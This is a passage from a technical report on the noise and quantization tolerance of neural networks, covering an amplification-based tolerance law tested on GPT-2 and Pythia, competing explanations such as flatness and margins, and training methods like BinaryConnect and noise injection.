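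Most deep networks have residual connections, which add the output of each block to its input instead of replacing it:

h_next = h + s × F(h)

The number s scales the contribution F(h) of the block. Noise inside the block reaches the sum with the same factor s, so its contribution to G² carries a factor of s²:

G² = G₀² + κs²D

G₀² comes from the first and last layers, and κ depends on the architecture. G² grows with depth if s stays fixed, but not if s shrinks as 1/√D, because s²D then stays constant.

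Normalizing the input of each block has a similar effect without any explicit scaling. Every block then adds a contribution of about the same size, and the running sum h grows roughly as the square root of the number of blocks. The contribution of block l to G² shrinks as 1/l, so G² grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is only logarithmic in the number of blocks.

Tarawneh tested the scaling on small fully connected networks with 8 to 64 layers, trained on pictures of clothing. As the networks got deeper, the tolerance limit fell from 0.38 to 0.20 with s fixed at 1/√8, but rose slightly from 0.38 to 0.41 with s = 1/√D. The two designs are identical at 8 layers, so the difference at 64 layers comes from the scaling, not from the residual connections.

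The growth law was less accurate for trained convolutional networks and vision transformers (image networks built like language models). Their amplification mostly stayed flat or fell with depth, because training had made them slightly weaken errors on the way to the output. In one vision transformer with scaled blocks, the limit rose from 0.40 at 2 layers to 0.55 at 32. The depth formula is therefore a guide to how a network's design affects its tolerance, but G still has to be measured.

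### Tests of the law

The law η_c = Λ/G worked better than the growth formula. Across thirteen trained architectures at various depths, Λ averaged 1.45 with a standard deviation of 14%. Excluding one badly trained network, individual values ranged from 1.17 to 1.81, so a prediction that uses the average can be off by about a quarter.

Tarawneh also compared how fast the limit falls with depth to how fast G rises. The two rates agreed within their 95% intervals in twelve of the thirteen architectures, though in many of these both rates are close to zero, so they would agree easily. Agreement is more informative where there is a clear trend, as in the fully connected networks with fixed s, where G grew as D^0.29 and the limit fell as D^−0.32.

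Narrow plain networks, with 32 units per layer, were the exception. Their limit fell as D^−0.70, although G grew only as D^0.55. These networks had the largest amplification, so the disturbance at their limit was probably too large for a theory that assumes small errors. With 128 units per layer, most of the gap between the two exponents disappeared.

The law also applies to language models that Tarawneh did not train. For these, the limit is the noise level that halves the model's next-token accuracy. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, a measured limit of 0.146 and a G of 7.26, so Λ = 0.146 × 7.26 = 1.06. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a G of 3.39, so the law predicts a limit of 1.06/3.39 = 0.31. Tarawneh measured 0.301. The table applies the same Λ of 1.06 to the other models. The linearity check is the ratio of G measured with 0.2% noise to G measured with 1% noise, which should be 1 if the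 noise is small enough for the theory.

| Model | Layers | G | Linearity check | Predicted limit | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 5.49 | 1.01 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 3.85 | 1.00 | 0.275 | 0.261 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 3.39 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 5.55 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 7.52 | 1.01 | 0.141 | 0.202 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 29.69 | 1.01 | 0.036 | 0.126 |
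| Pythia-160M | 12 | 52.70 | 1.56 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 84.82 | 1.87 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Within the GPT-2 family, the predictions are accurate to within about 6%. However, the value of Λ from image networks, 1.45, does not carry over to GPT-2 and would give a prediction of 0.43 for GPT-2 XL. An engineer therefore has to measure the limit of at least one related model first. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider, so their greater tolerance may not be due to depth.

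The two smallest Pythia models fail the linearity check, so it is clear in advance that the law does not apply to them. Pythia-410M is a more serious problem because it passes the check but has a limit 3.5 times the predicted one. Tarawneh has no explanation for this.

The limit also describes a network that has nearly stopped working. At a noise level of 0.30, GPT-2 XL predicts 22% of tokens correctly instead of 45%. An engineer is more likely to want the noise level that causes a small loss, such as the 2% that Feng and colleagues allowed for Llama-3. If accuracy depends only on ηG, that level should also be proportional to 1/G, with a smaller constant than Λ, but Tarawneh tested only the halfway point.

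### Evidence from larger models

Independent measurements support the idea that amplification separates tolerant models from fragile ones. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of five Qwen3 models to 3 bits. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, kept 31% of its accuracy above chance, and the largest, with 14 billion, kept 88%, so the number of bits alone does not predict the damage well.

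The researchers followed the error from layer to layer. They expressed it as a noise-to-signal ratio R and found that it closely follows

R_next ≈ gR + Q

where Q is the error that the current block adds and g is the factor by which the block multiplies the error it receives. In the smaller models, g stayed above 1 through the middle layers. In the larger ones, it was mostly around 1 or slightly below. The larger models also added less new error in most layers, so weaker amplification was only part of their advantage. At 2 bits, all five models failed.

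The effect of rounding errors also depended on the task. Zhou and colleagues compared three texts and found the worst signal-to-noise ratio inside the layers on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, mostly because their activations aligned more closely with the rounding errors. An engineer should therefore measure G on data that resemble the intended use.

G also has to be calculated from the final weights. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that 3-bit rounding does more damage late in training, as the steps of gradient descent get smaller. Training with noise raises the limit but makes it fall faster with depth.

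### Converting noise into bits

The tolerance limit is a noise level, but an engineer usually has to choose a number of bits. The relative rounding error is about Δ/√12 divided by the typical size of the numbers. How fast it shrinks with more bits depends on the rule for choosing the step Δ. Tarawneh compared two rules, in which q is the number of positive grid points and roughly doubles with each bit:

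- The min-max rule, which Khan and colleagues also used, sets Δ = max|x|/q. Each additional bit halves the error.
- The other rule comes from a training method called LSQ (learned step size quantization) and sets Δ = 2 × average|x|/√q. Each additional bit divides the error by only √2, because part of it goes into extending the grid to larger numbers.

In the experiments, each additional bit reduced the error by a factor of 2^1.04 under the min-max rule and 2^0.53 to 2^0.57 under the LSQ rule, close to the theoretical values.

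The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of a million normally distributed weights, with a maximum of 4.9 times the typical size.

| Bits | Relative error, min-max rule | Relative error, LSQ rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The LSQ rule is better at 3 or 4 bits because it does not widen the grid to include a single extreme weight. It is worse at 6 or 8 bits, where clipping is rare and the rule still uses bits to cover a wider range.

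If the limit falls with depth as D^−α and the error falls with the number of bits b as 2^(−γb), the number of bits at which the network reaches its limit is

b_c = (α/γ) × log₂D + a constant

Every doubling of the depth therefore requires α/γ more bits. For the narrow plain networks, α = 0.70 and γ = 0.53 give an increase of 1.31 bits, and Tarawneh measured 1.24. In GPT-2, the limit instead doubles between 12 and 48 layers, so the largest model should need about one bit fewer than the smallest under the min-max rule and two bits fewer under the LSQ rule. Tarawneh did not test this prediction.

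The conversion assumes that rounding errors do as much harm as random noise of the same size. This was roughly true in the fully connected networks. Rounding was up to about 1.5 times as harmful as noise in the convolutional networks and vision transformers, and about twice as harmful in one badly trained network. An extra bit of precision would be a sensible allowance for this difference.

### Flat minima

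An older explanation attributes tolerance to the shape of the loss. Training ends near a minimum, a set of weights from which every small step increases the loss. If the loss rises only slowly in all directions, the minimum is flat, and small changes to the weights do little harm. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. They argued that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits to describe, and that a network with a short description is less likely to have memorised its training examples. On this view, flatness makes a network both more tolerant of rounding and more accurate on new data.

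Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the curvature at almost any minimum can be made as large as one likes without changing a single prediction. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the slopes and curvature of the loss. By another common definition of flatness, the volume of the region with nearly the same loss, every minimum they considered was infinitely flat.

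Networks that give the same output can differ in how well they tolerate weight errors. Let a network's output be w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), with x = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 1, which gives an output of 1. Independent errors of typical size 0.1 in both weights change the output by about √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. Now let w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The output is still 1, but an error of 0.1 in w₂ is multiplied by 10 and changes the output by 1.

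Relative errors avoid this problem. If each weight has a 10% error, w₁ is off by 1 and w₂ by 0.01. The first error changes the output by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the second by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the total is 0.14 as before. Tarawneh's noise is relative, so G does not change when whole layers are rescaled. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly corrected the definition of flatness by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights.

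G² measures how fast the output probabilities change as relative noise increases, so it is itself a kind of curvature. Flatness and amplification therefore partly overlap as explanations of tolerance. When flatness is measured in relative units, a network with a low G is at a flat point almost by definition, and so it tolerates noise. Tolerance of rounding is not evidence for the separate claim that flat minima generalise better.

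*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) distinguishes rescaling a whole layer from rescaling a single unit, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights by some number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Rescaling a unit also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can still change G because it alters the typical size of the weights in a matrix relative to the individual weights. This is a flaw for a theory of generalisation but an advantage for predicting the effect of quantization, because a quantizer with one grid per matrix also depends on these relative sizes. A single unit with very large weights makes the grid coarser for all the others.

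*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) also replies to Dinh and colleagues, but its argument has less bearing on tolerance. It points out that rescaling layers cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because rescaling preserves the ratios between curvatures within a layer. Some of the distinction between flat and sharp minima therefore remains, but the argument does not provide a unit for comparing the noise tolerance of two networks.

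### Margins

A classifier should be able to absorb more noise if its highest score leads the second highest by a wide margin. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021) gives an earlier bound of this kind. Suppose that the chosen class leads another class by δ, and that every weight has independent, symmetric noise with variance v. The noise in the lead then has a variance of about v × Σ(∂δ/∂w)². The probability that it wipes out the lead is at most

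v × Σ(∂δ/∂w)² / (2δ²)

Summing this over the other classes bounds the probability that the decision changes. The numerator plays the same role as G², but the margin is in the denominator, so doubling the margin should cut the bound to a quarter.

Tarawneh found a much weaker effect. Changing the training labels altered the median margin, relative to the size of the scores, by up to a factor of five, but larger margins raised the tolerance limit by only 9% to 16% in networks with 8 layers and by at most 12% in networks with 16. Including the margin in the law worsened its predictions of the effect of depth in eleven of thirteen architectures.

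Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, came to the opposite conclusion. They changed the training loss so that the correct class had to lead by a set amount, then flipped random bits in the stored weights. With 1% of the bits flipped, one 4-bit network was 15 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained with the ordinary loss. Pfahler and Yayla (2021), in *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks*, had also found that margins inside the network, between each unit's weighted sum and its threshold, were strongly related to bit error tolerance.

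The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Yayla and Kumar compared accuracies at a fixed error rate, where accuracy may be falling steeply, so a modest shift in the limit can produce a large difference. Bit flips are also rarer and larger than Gaussian noise. The new loss may have lowered the amplification, which Yayla and Kumar did not measure, as well as widening the margins. Wider margins probably help, but G is more useful for predicting tolerance across different architectures.

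### Error cancellation

Chen and colleagues attributed the low error of trained language models to cancellation. In Qwen3-32B, the change that a block adds because of quantization tends to point against the error it receives. Over the whole model, this interaction cancelled 63% of the growth in squared relative error. When the researchers removed the interaction in blocks 17 to 48 without changing the size of each block's error, the final relative error was 2.94 times as large. With random weights, there was almost no cancellation.

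Tarawneh looked for cancellation between new and inherited errors in fully connected and convolutional networks and found essentially none. Chen and colleagues may have measured something different. They traced 99.9% of the cancellation to how a block responds to an error in its input, and almost none to errors in the block's own weights. Tarawneh appears to count that response as part of the inherited error, as do Zhou and colleagues, who also found only a small interaction between inherited and new errors. In Zhou and colleagues' equation, the cancellation would appear as a smaller g.

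This kind of cancellation is therefore one way a network can have low amplification, so the two explanations are compatible. It seems to be absent from Tarawneh's plain networks after ordinary training, where each layer enlarged the inherited error by 1% to 5%.

### Heavy tails

Activations have heavy tails when a few of them are much larger than the rest. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) attributes these tails to residual connections. A layer that mixes many independent numbers produces sums that are close to normally distributed, but a residual connection also carries the original extreme values forward.

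Rounding the weights to 8 bits and the activations to 6 reduced the average accuracy of a 24-layer language model with residual connections from 45.2% to 34.8% on eight tests, which is about chance level. The same rounding reduced the accuracy of a 24-layer model without residual connections only from 43.5% to 41.4%, but the method that made this model trainable ran at about a third of the speed of standard training.

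Tarawneh also found that activations became more heavy-tailed with depth in residual convolutional networks. Two designs had similarly extreme activations at 64 layers, but only one needed more bits than its noise limit predicted, and most of that excess disappeared after longer training. Heavy tails alone therefore did not make rounding unusually harmful.

The choice of quantizer probably explains much of the disagreement. Noise scaled to the typical size of the activations does not depend on the largest one, so heavy tails need not lower the tolerance limit. Heavy tails matter when noise is converted into bits, because a grid that covers the largest activation is too coarse for the others. Tarawneh mostly used the LSQ rule, which sets the step from the average and clips extreme values. Ji and colleagues used one simple grid for all the activations of a layer and deliberately left out the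 usual methods for handling outliers.

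## Training a network to tolerate distortion

Engineers can make a network more tolerant by having it compute with distorted weights during training, so that gradient descent looks for weights that still work when distorted. Rounding makes this difficult because each update is tiny. If an update moves a weight from +1 to 0.99, taking the sign turns it back into +1 and the update is lost. Courbariaux and colleagues avoided this in BinaryConnect by adding up the updates in the latent weights.

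### The training loop

Merolla and colleagues extended the method from signs to any projection. For each batch of examples, their algorithm takes five steps:

1. Project the latent weights w to get working weights p = Proj(w), for example their signs.
2. Run the batch through the network with p and compute the loss L.
3. Compute the gradient ∂L/∂p, again with p.
4. Apply this gradient to the latent weights: w ← w − λ ∂L/∂p, where λ is the step size.
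5. Clip every latent weight to the range from −c to c.

Without steps 1 and 5, this is ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose a latent weight is 0.035, so the network computes with +1, and each update subtracts 0.01. The working weight stays at +1 for three updates and becomes −1 at the fourth, when the latent weight reaches −0.005. A latent weight of 5 would need about 500 of these updates to change sign, but clipping it to 1 reduces this to about 100.

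Courbariaux and colleagues clipped latent weights at ±1 because increasing their magnitude further does not change their sign. The IBM group set the limit relative to the standard deviation of the initial weights. On CIFAR-10 they used half the standard deviation, so more than half of the weights started beyond the limit. On ImageNet the limit started at 4.5 standard deviations.

*Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues, 2021) showed that several quantization methods differ mainly in which copy of the weights they use to compute the gradient and which copy they update.

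| Method | Computes the gradient with | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryConnect | Projected weights | Latent weights |
| ProxQuant | Projected weights | Projected weights |
| Post-training quantization | Latent weights | Latent weights |

ProxQuant fails with plain rounding, for the reason given at the start of this section. It needs a projection that moves weights only part of the way to their quantized values.

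BinaryConnect also has a random version, which turns a latent weight w between −1 and 1 into +1 with probability (w + 1)/2 and into −1 otherwise. A latent weight of 0.4 becomes +1 in 70% of batches and −1 in 30%, for an average of 0.4. Courbariaux and colleagues measured this version's 8.27% error on CIFAR-10 using the real-valued latent weights rather than binary ones.

The stochastic multiplicative rule of Merolla and colleagues draws the sign with similar odds but roughly keeps the weight's size, multiplying it by a random factor between ½ and 2. (Their printed formula would make most of the strongly negative weights positive, so presumably the odds were meant to apply to the absolute value.) A weight at 0.4 of the maximum then averages 0.2 of the maximum. Courbariaux and colleagues had designed their random rule to preserve the average, but the biased rule of Merolla and colleagues gave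 the lowest error in the IBM study.

### The straight-through estimator

The true derivative of the loss with respect to a latent weight is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the weight does not flip its sign. Step 4 instead treats the projection as having a slope of 1. This substitution is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013.

Ye, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity*, which appeared at a conference in 2026, write rounding as an addition:

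y = s × round(x/s) = x + sδ

Here s is the grid step and δ is the rounding error in steps. The estimator treats δ as a constant, so dy/dx = 1. With s = 0.1, an x of 0.37 rounds to 0.4. Raising x to 0.38 leaves y at 0.4, although a slope of 1 would raise it by 0.01. Over longer distances the slope does average 1, since raising x by 1 also raises y by 1. When y is the sign of x, the average slope is 1 only between −1 and 1, where y rises from −1 to +1. Beyond that range y is constant, which is another reason to clip there.

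### Binary activations

When only the weights are binary, the gradient in step 3 is exact for the binary network. The only approximation is applying that gradient to the latent weights.

Binary activations put a sign function in every layer, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. The sign function's true slope is zero, and with it no gradient would reach the earlier layers. The straight-through estimator substitutes a nonzero slope, but a network with 20 binary layers may apply this approximation 20 times in a row, and the errors can build up.

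Ye and colleagues blame unstable training on the absence of δ from the gradient. Their correction changes how the network converts the rounded numbers q back to the original scale. The usual conversion reverses the scaling that preceded the rounding. They instead fit a straight line that predicts the original numbers x from q:

g(q) = mean(x) + [Cov(x, q) / (Var(q) + λ)] × (q − mean(q))

In this formula λ is a small constant, 0.01 in all their experiments, that keeps the slope from becoming too large when q hardly varies. The slope and the averages depend on all the numbers in the group, so the rounding errors now influence the gradient.

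For example, a 1-bit grid from 0.1 to 1.3 rounds a group of four activations, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, to q = 0, 0, 0 and 1. The usual conversion maps these back to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.4. The fitted line gives 0.247 for each zero and 1.260 for the one, which preserves the average and reduces the total squared error from 0.100 to 0.049.

Ye and colleagues trained a version of the language model Gemma 3 with about a billion weights on 6.5 billion tokens at several precisions. The table gives the model's validation accuracy when a separate line was fitted to each block of 128 numbers.

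| Activation bits | Weight bits | Straight-through estimator | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 42.54% | 42.74% |
| 4 | 1 | 40.36% | 40.68% |
| 2 | 2 | 37.94% | 40.27% |
| 1 | 1 | 33.97% | 37.51% |

The correction hardly matters at 4 bits but adds 3.5 points when both weights and activations have 1 bit. In a much smaller model, with 11 million weights, 1-bit training with the straight-through estimator was unstable even at a lower learning rate, while training with the correction converged smoothly. Ye and colleagues argue that the straight-through estimator prevents earlier layers from adapting to rounding errors. This claim is too strong, because the network still computes its loss with the rounded values, and the results at 4 bits show that it adapts well.

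### Are activations as tolerant as weights?

Merolla and colleagues conjectured at the end of their 2016 paper that networks trained with binary activations would also tolerate other distortions of their activations. A direct test would be to train such a network and then run it with noisy or full-precision activations, as the IBM group had done with weights.

The Gemma results show how much accuracy a network loses when it trains with coarse activations. With the straight-through estimator, reducing the weights from 4 bits to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and then reducing the activations from 4 bits to 1 lowered it by another 6.4. With the fitted line, the losses were 2.1 and 3.2 points. Activations were therefore harder to binarize than weights, but about half of the 6.4-point loss came from the training method. Each row of the table is a separately trained network, so the results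 do not show whether a single network tolerates a change in its activations.

Binary activations can also absorb errors completely. Yayla and Kumar explain this with a unit whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1 and whose output depends only on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Flipping one weight changes the sum by 2. If a unit has 1,152 inputs and 1% of its weights flip at random, about 12 weights change and the sum typically moves by 2 × √12, or about 7. A unit whose sum was 40 above its threshold still gives the same output, whereas a ReLU unit with a positive sum would pass the error on to the next layer.

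Yayla and Kumar report that earlier attempts to train for tolerance by widening this gap in every hidden unit failed. A hidden unit can change its output without affecting the network's answer, which means much of the extra tolerance is wasted.

### Why clipping helps

Merolla and colleagues offered two explanations for the tolerance of their networks. One treats clipping as a limit on the largest weight. In optimization theory, a proximal method takes an ordinary gradient step to some point v and then moves to the point x that minimises

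R(x) + |x − v|²/(2λ)

where R is a penalty. If R is zero when every weight lies between −c and c and infinite otherwise, the best x is the closest point to v within the limits. Finding it means clipping each weight separately. Gradient descent with clipping therefore minimises the loss under the condition that no weight exceeds c in magnitude.

Limiting the size of each weight favours solutions that use many weights. Suppose a unit receives four inputs of 1 and should produce a sum of 1. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) both work, but a limit of 0.25 permits only the second set. Independent errors of 10% in each weight change the first sum by about 0.10 and the second by about 0.25 × 0.10 × √4 = 0.05. This fits the later bit-error experiments, in which clipped networks appeared to rely on more of their weights.

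The theory of proximal methods assumes a convex loss, meaning one with a single valley, but neural network losses are not convex. The theory also explains only which solutions clipping rules out. The finding that the remaining solutions tolerate more distortion comes from the experiments.

### Why random distortion helps

The other explanation applies to random projections. If φ(w) is a randomly distorted copy of the weights, training minimises the average loss

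E[L(φ(w))]

instead of L(w). This smooths out narrow valleys. For example, let the loss near w = 1 be 100(w − 1)² and the loss near w = 3 be 0.1 + (w − 3)². Without noise, w = 1 is the better choice because its loss is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the average loss at w = 1 but only 0.01 at w = 3, so training now prefers the wider valley.

The argument is weaker for a deterministic sign function, which turns the loss into a series of flat steps instead of smoothing it. Merolla and colleagues suggested that the gradient still becomes smoother to some extent, but they did not demonstrate this. The argument also covers only the distortion used in training, so it can't by itself explain why tolerance to one distortion carried over to others.

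For small multiplicative noise, a short calculation shows what training penalises. The noise changes weight i by dᵢ = ηwᵢεᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i and Hᵢⱼ are its second derivatives, the loss after the change is approximately

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ ΣΣ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The average of dᵢ is zero, so the slopes drop out. The average of dᵢdⱼ is zero for two different weights and η²wᵢ² when i = j. This leaves

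E[L(w + d)] ≈ L(w) + (η²/2) Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

Training with multiplicative noise therefore adds a penalty on weights that are both large and in a direction of high curvature.

Suppose the loss for the six-weight unit from the beginning of the report is half the squared error of the unit's sum. Then Hᵢᵢ is the squared input xᵢ², and the penalty is (η²/2) Σ(wᵢxᵢ)². The squared products add up to 0.706, so 10% noise adds 0.0035 to the loss. This agrees with the typical error of 0.084 calculated earlier, since half of 0.084² is also 0.0035. The first weight accounts for 69% of the penalty. Training would make the unit rely less on that product and spread the sum over others, which clipping also encourages.

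Additive noise leads to a different penalty, (σ²/2) Σ Hᵢᵢ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*. Multiplicative noise never changes a weight of zero, so training with it does not penalise high curvature there, even though a small additive error could do a lot of harm. Training with multiplicative noise alone may therefore not protect a network against additive errors.

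Both formulas assume small noise. They also assume independent errors, because errors that several weights share would bring in the other second derivatives.

### Which distortions each method covers

The IBM group tested many distortions on the same networks, but most later studies trained for one purpose and tested only that.

| Training method | Distortions in the tests | Evidence that tolerance carried over |
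|---|---|---|
| Projected weights, Merolla and colleagues | Signs, three values, noise and powers, all on weights | Yes, between all of these |
| Noise on attention scores, Pandey and colleagues | Rounding of weights and activations to between 4 and 8 bits | Yes, from noise to rounding; they tested no hardware noise or bit errors |
| Margin in the loss, Yayla and Kumar | Random bit flips in weights | Tolerance arose without flips in training; they tested no other errors |
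| Fitted line, Ye and colleagues | Rounding, and setting small weights to zero | Not tested; each network used the same distortion in training and testing |
| Quantized training, Wang and colleagues | Gaussian noise on activations | Only with a fixed grid |

Quantizing the network during training is the natural choice when the final number format is known. The other methods are useful when the format is unknown, the hardware makes random errors, or ordinary quantized training becomes unstable.

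### Noise on attention scores

Pandey and colleagues add noise only in a model's attention layers. For each token, an attention layer scores other tokens and converts the scores zᵢ into positive shares pᵢ that add to 1, with the softmax function pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σexp(zⱼ). The layer then averages information from those tokens according to their shares.

The effect of a small score error on the shares depends on the shares themselves. Pandey and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the size of the softmax function's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes:

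‖J‖² = Σpᵢ² − 2Σpᵢ³ + (Σpᵢ²)²

If one token receives all the attention, the sensitivity is zero. If two tokens receive half each, it is √(½ − ½ + ¼) = 0.5, and if a hundred tokens receive equal shares, it is about 0.1. The method adds Gaussian noise to the scores with a standard deviation of half this sensitivity, so it adds the most noise when attention is split almost equally between two tokens. The measured sensitivity fell during training.

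SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, gained the most. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, fine-tuning with noise raised its ImageNet accuracy from 32.5% to 69.8% under one post-training method and from 51.2% to 60.1% under another. The full-precision model reached 86.7%. At 8 bits, the gains were about half a percentage point.

For two language models with 3 billion weights, noise raised average accuracy in 20 of 24 comparisons, but by less than one point in 18 of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average gain was 0.2 points at 4 bits and 0.8 at 8 bits. Better tolerance of rounding should have helped more at 4 bits, so some of this gain may come from a better fine-tuned model.

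Combining the noise with quantization-aware training raised the accuracy of a 4-bit SigLIP from 30.31% to 31.37%. Noise a hundred times as strong lowered it to 27.69%. These accuracies are so far below 69.8% that the experiments probably used different set-ups, and they do not show whether training with noise or training with quantization is better.

### A margin in the loss

Training with random bit flips can be slow because the computer must decide whether to flip each stored bit. MCEL, the margin-based loss of Yayla and Kumar, avoids this step. It subtracts a margin m from the score of the correct class before calculating the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that class.

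Suppose there are two classes with scores of 5 and 0, and the first is correct. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.007, so training can barely reduce it further. With m = 32, the loss is log(1 + e²⁷), or about 27, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Enlarging all the scores would also reduce this loss, but it would not make the network more tolerant. MCEL therefore first passes each score y through 100 × tanh(y/100), which hardly changes small scores but keeps every score below 100.

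Yayla and Kumar tested binary, 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit networks on four image datasets. In 4-bit networks, the average lead of the top score became about 20 times as large on the two easier datasets but only tripled on the two harder ones, where the networks also tolerated fewer bit errors. The benefit was smaller at 8 bits than at 2 or 4 bits.

The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy without bit flips in training, so the experiments show that a margin helps, but not that it works as well as training with the expected errors. The modified hinge loss, an older margin-based loss, had worked for binary networks but substantially lowered accuracy when tested with multi-bit weights.

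### Quantized training against analog noise

Wang and colleagues tested whether quantized training protects a network against noise that was absent from training. They added Gaussian noise of the same absolute strength after every layer and measured the noise level at which CIFAR-10 accuracy fell halfway to chance. This is the closest test of the 2016 conjecture about activations, although the networks used 4 or 8 bits instead of one.

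The result depended on the activation grid. A fitted grid has separate steps for different activations, while a fixed grid uses one step that the researchers chose for the whole network. The table gives the halfway noise level for 4-bit networks.

| Network | Full precision | 4 bits, fitted grid | 4 bits, best fixed grid | Noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.154 | 0.031 | 0.230 | 2.96 |
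| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.281 | 0.665 | 3.02 |

Quantized training with a fitted grid made VGG-11 and ResNet-18 less tolerant of distortion than they were at full precision. A fixed grid made them more tolerant, but it lowered VGG-11's noise-free accuracy from 87.7% to 78.3% and ResNet-18's by only half a point. When the step was slightly too large, both networks failed completely.

Wang and colleagues did not establish the reason, but a likely one is that a coarse fixed grid forces the network to use larger activations. With a step of 8, any activation below 4 rounds to zero. Noise of a fixed size then does less harm because it is smaller relative to the activations.

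Training with noise raised the limit 19-fold for VGG-11 and 6-fold for ResNet-18. Larger activations may explain part of this gain, since the noise did not grow with them. The researchers trained a new network for each noise level, so the limit does not show that any single network tolerates every level below it. Adding quantization to noisy training neither increased nor reduced the tolerance, so an engineer can use quantization to make the network smaller without losing tolerance to noise.

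### The gain shrinks with depth

Tarawneh used noise proportional to the typical size of the weights and activations, so a network could not reduce the noise's relative effect by enlarging them. Training with this noise roughly doubled the tolerance limit of shallow networks. Deeper networks gained less, in every network type that Tarawneh trained this way. In the table, a gain of 1 means that training with noise made no difference.

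| Network | Gain when shallow | Gain when deep |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, fully connected | 1.9 | 1.3 at 16 layers, 1.0 at 24 |
| Residual, with contributions scaled by 1/√D | 2.2 at 8 layers | 1.9 at 64 |
| Residual convolutional, unscaled | 2.0 at 8 layers | 1.0 at 64 |
| The same with doubled training | 1.95 at 8 layers | 1.44 at 64 |
| Vision transformer | 2.0 at 2 layers | 1.67 at 16 |

Tarawneh tested plain networks on two sets of images, with ten random starts for each. Doubling the depth reduced the limit to about 62% of its previous value in networks with ordinary training and to 49% in networks trained with noise. The noise-trained networks were at least as tolerant as the others at every depth tested, but their advantage had disappeared by 24 layers.

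Insufficient training might explain the lost gain in deep networks. The 64-layer convolutional networks had learned poorly in 15 passes through the data, so Tarawneh repeated the experiment with 30, which recovered nearly half of the lost gain. Tarawneh did not test longer training on the plain networks. Their accuracy without noise was stable up to 16 layers, and most of the gain had already disappeared by that depth. Their accuracy fell at 24 layers, so insufficient training may have contributed to the loss there.

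Training with noise made every individual layer less sensitive and reduced G² to 30–40% of its original value at all depths. By the law η_c = Λ/G, this alone should raise the limit by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, even in a deep network. But Λ, the size of disturbance at which accuracy collapses, also fell. At 24 layers it was 0.59 times its value in an ordinarily trained network, which is enough to cancel a 1.7-fold gain.

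Deep networks trained with noise therefore respond less to small disturbances, but a smaller disturbance of the output is enough to make them fail. Training with noise might still help an engineer whose hardware makes only small errors, although Tarawneh measured the gain only at the halfway point.

The plain networks in these experiments had 32 units per layer, and the vision transformer was small too. Tarawneh did not train any language models with noise, so it is unknown whether the gain also shrinks with depth in large transformers.

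## What the tolerance costs in training

Training a network to work with coarse weights can have three drawbacks. The network may learn more slowly and need more steps to reach the same loss. It may also have less capacity, because a weight with two or sixteen possible values can express less than one with thousands, though a larger model can make up for this. Finally, quantization may add an error floor, a part of the loss that neither longer training nor a larger model removes.

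A single comparison rarely shows which of the three effects made a network worse. In the IBM experiments on ImageNet, the clipped network finished 3.9 points behind the unclipped one, and any of the three could explain the gap.

### Updates smaller than the grid step

In *Training Quantized Nets*, Li, De and colleagues (2017) analysed training without latent weights, where every weight must return to the grid after each update. Rounding to the nearest grid point then erases every update smaller than half the grid step Δ.

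Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with odds that preserve the average, as in the random version of BinaryConnect. Small updates now count on average, but each one adds noise. Suppose an update should move a weight by u, which is less than Δ. The weight jumps by Δ with probability u/Δ and otherwise stays where it is. The mean squared error of this move is

Δ² × (u/Δ) × (1 − u/Δ) ≤ Δu

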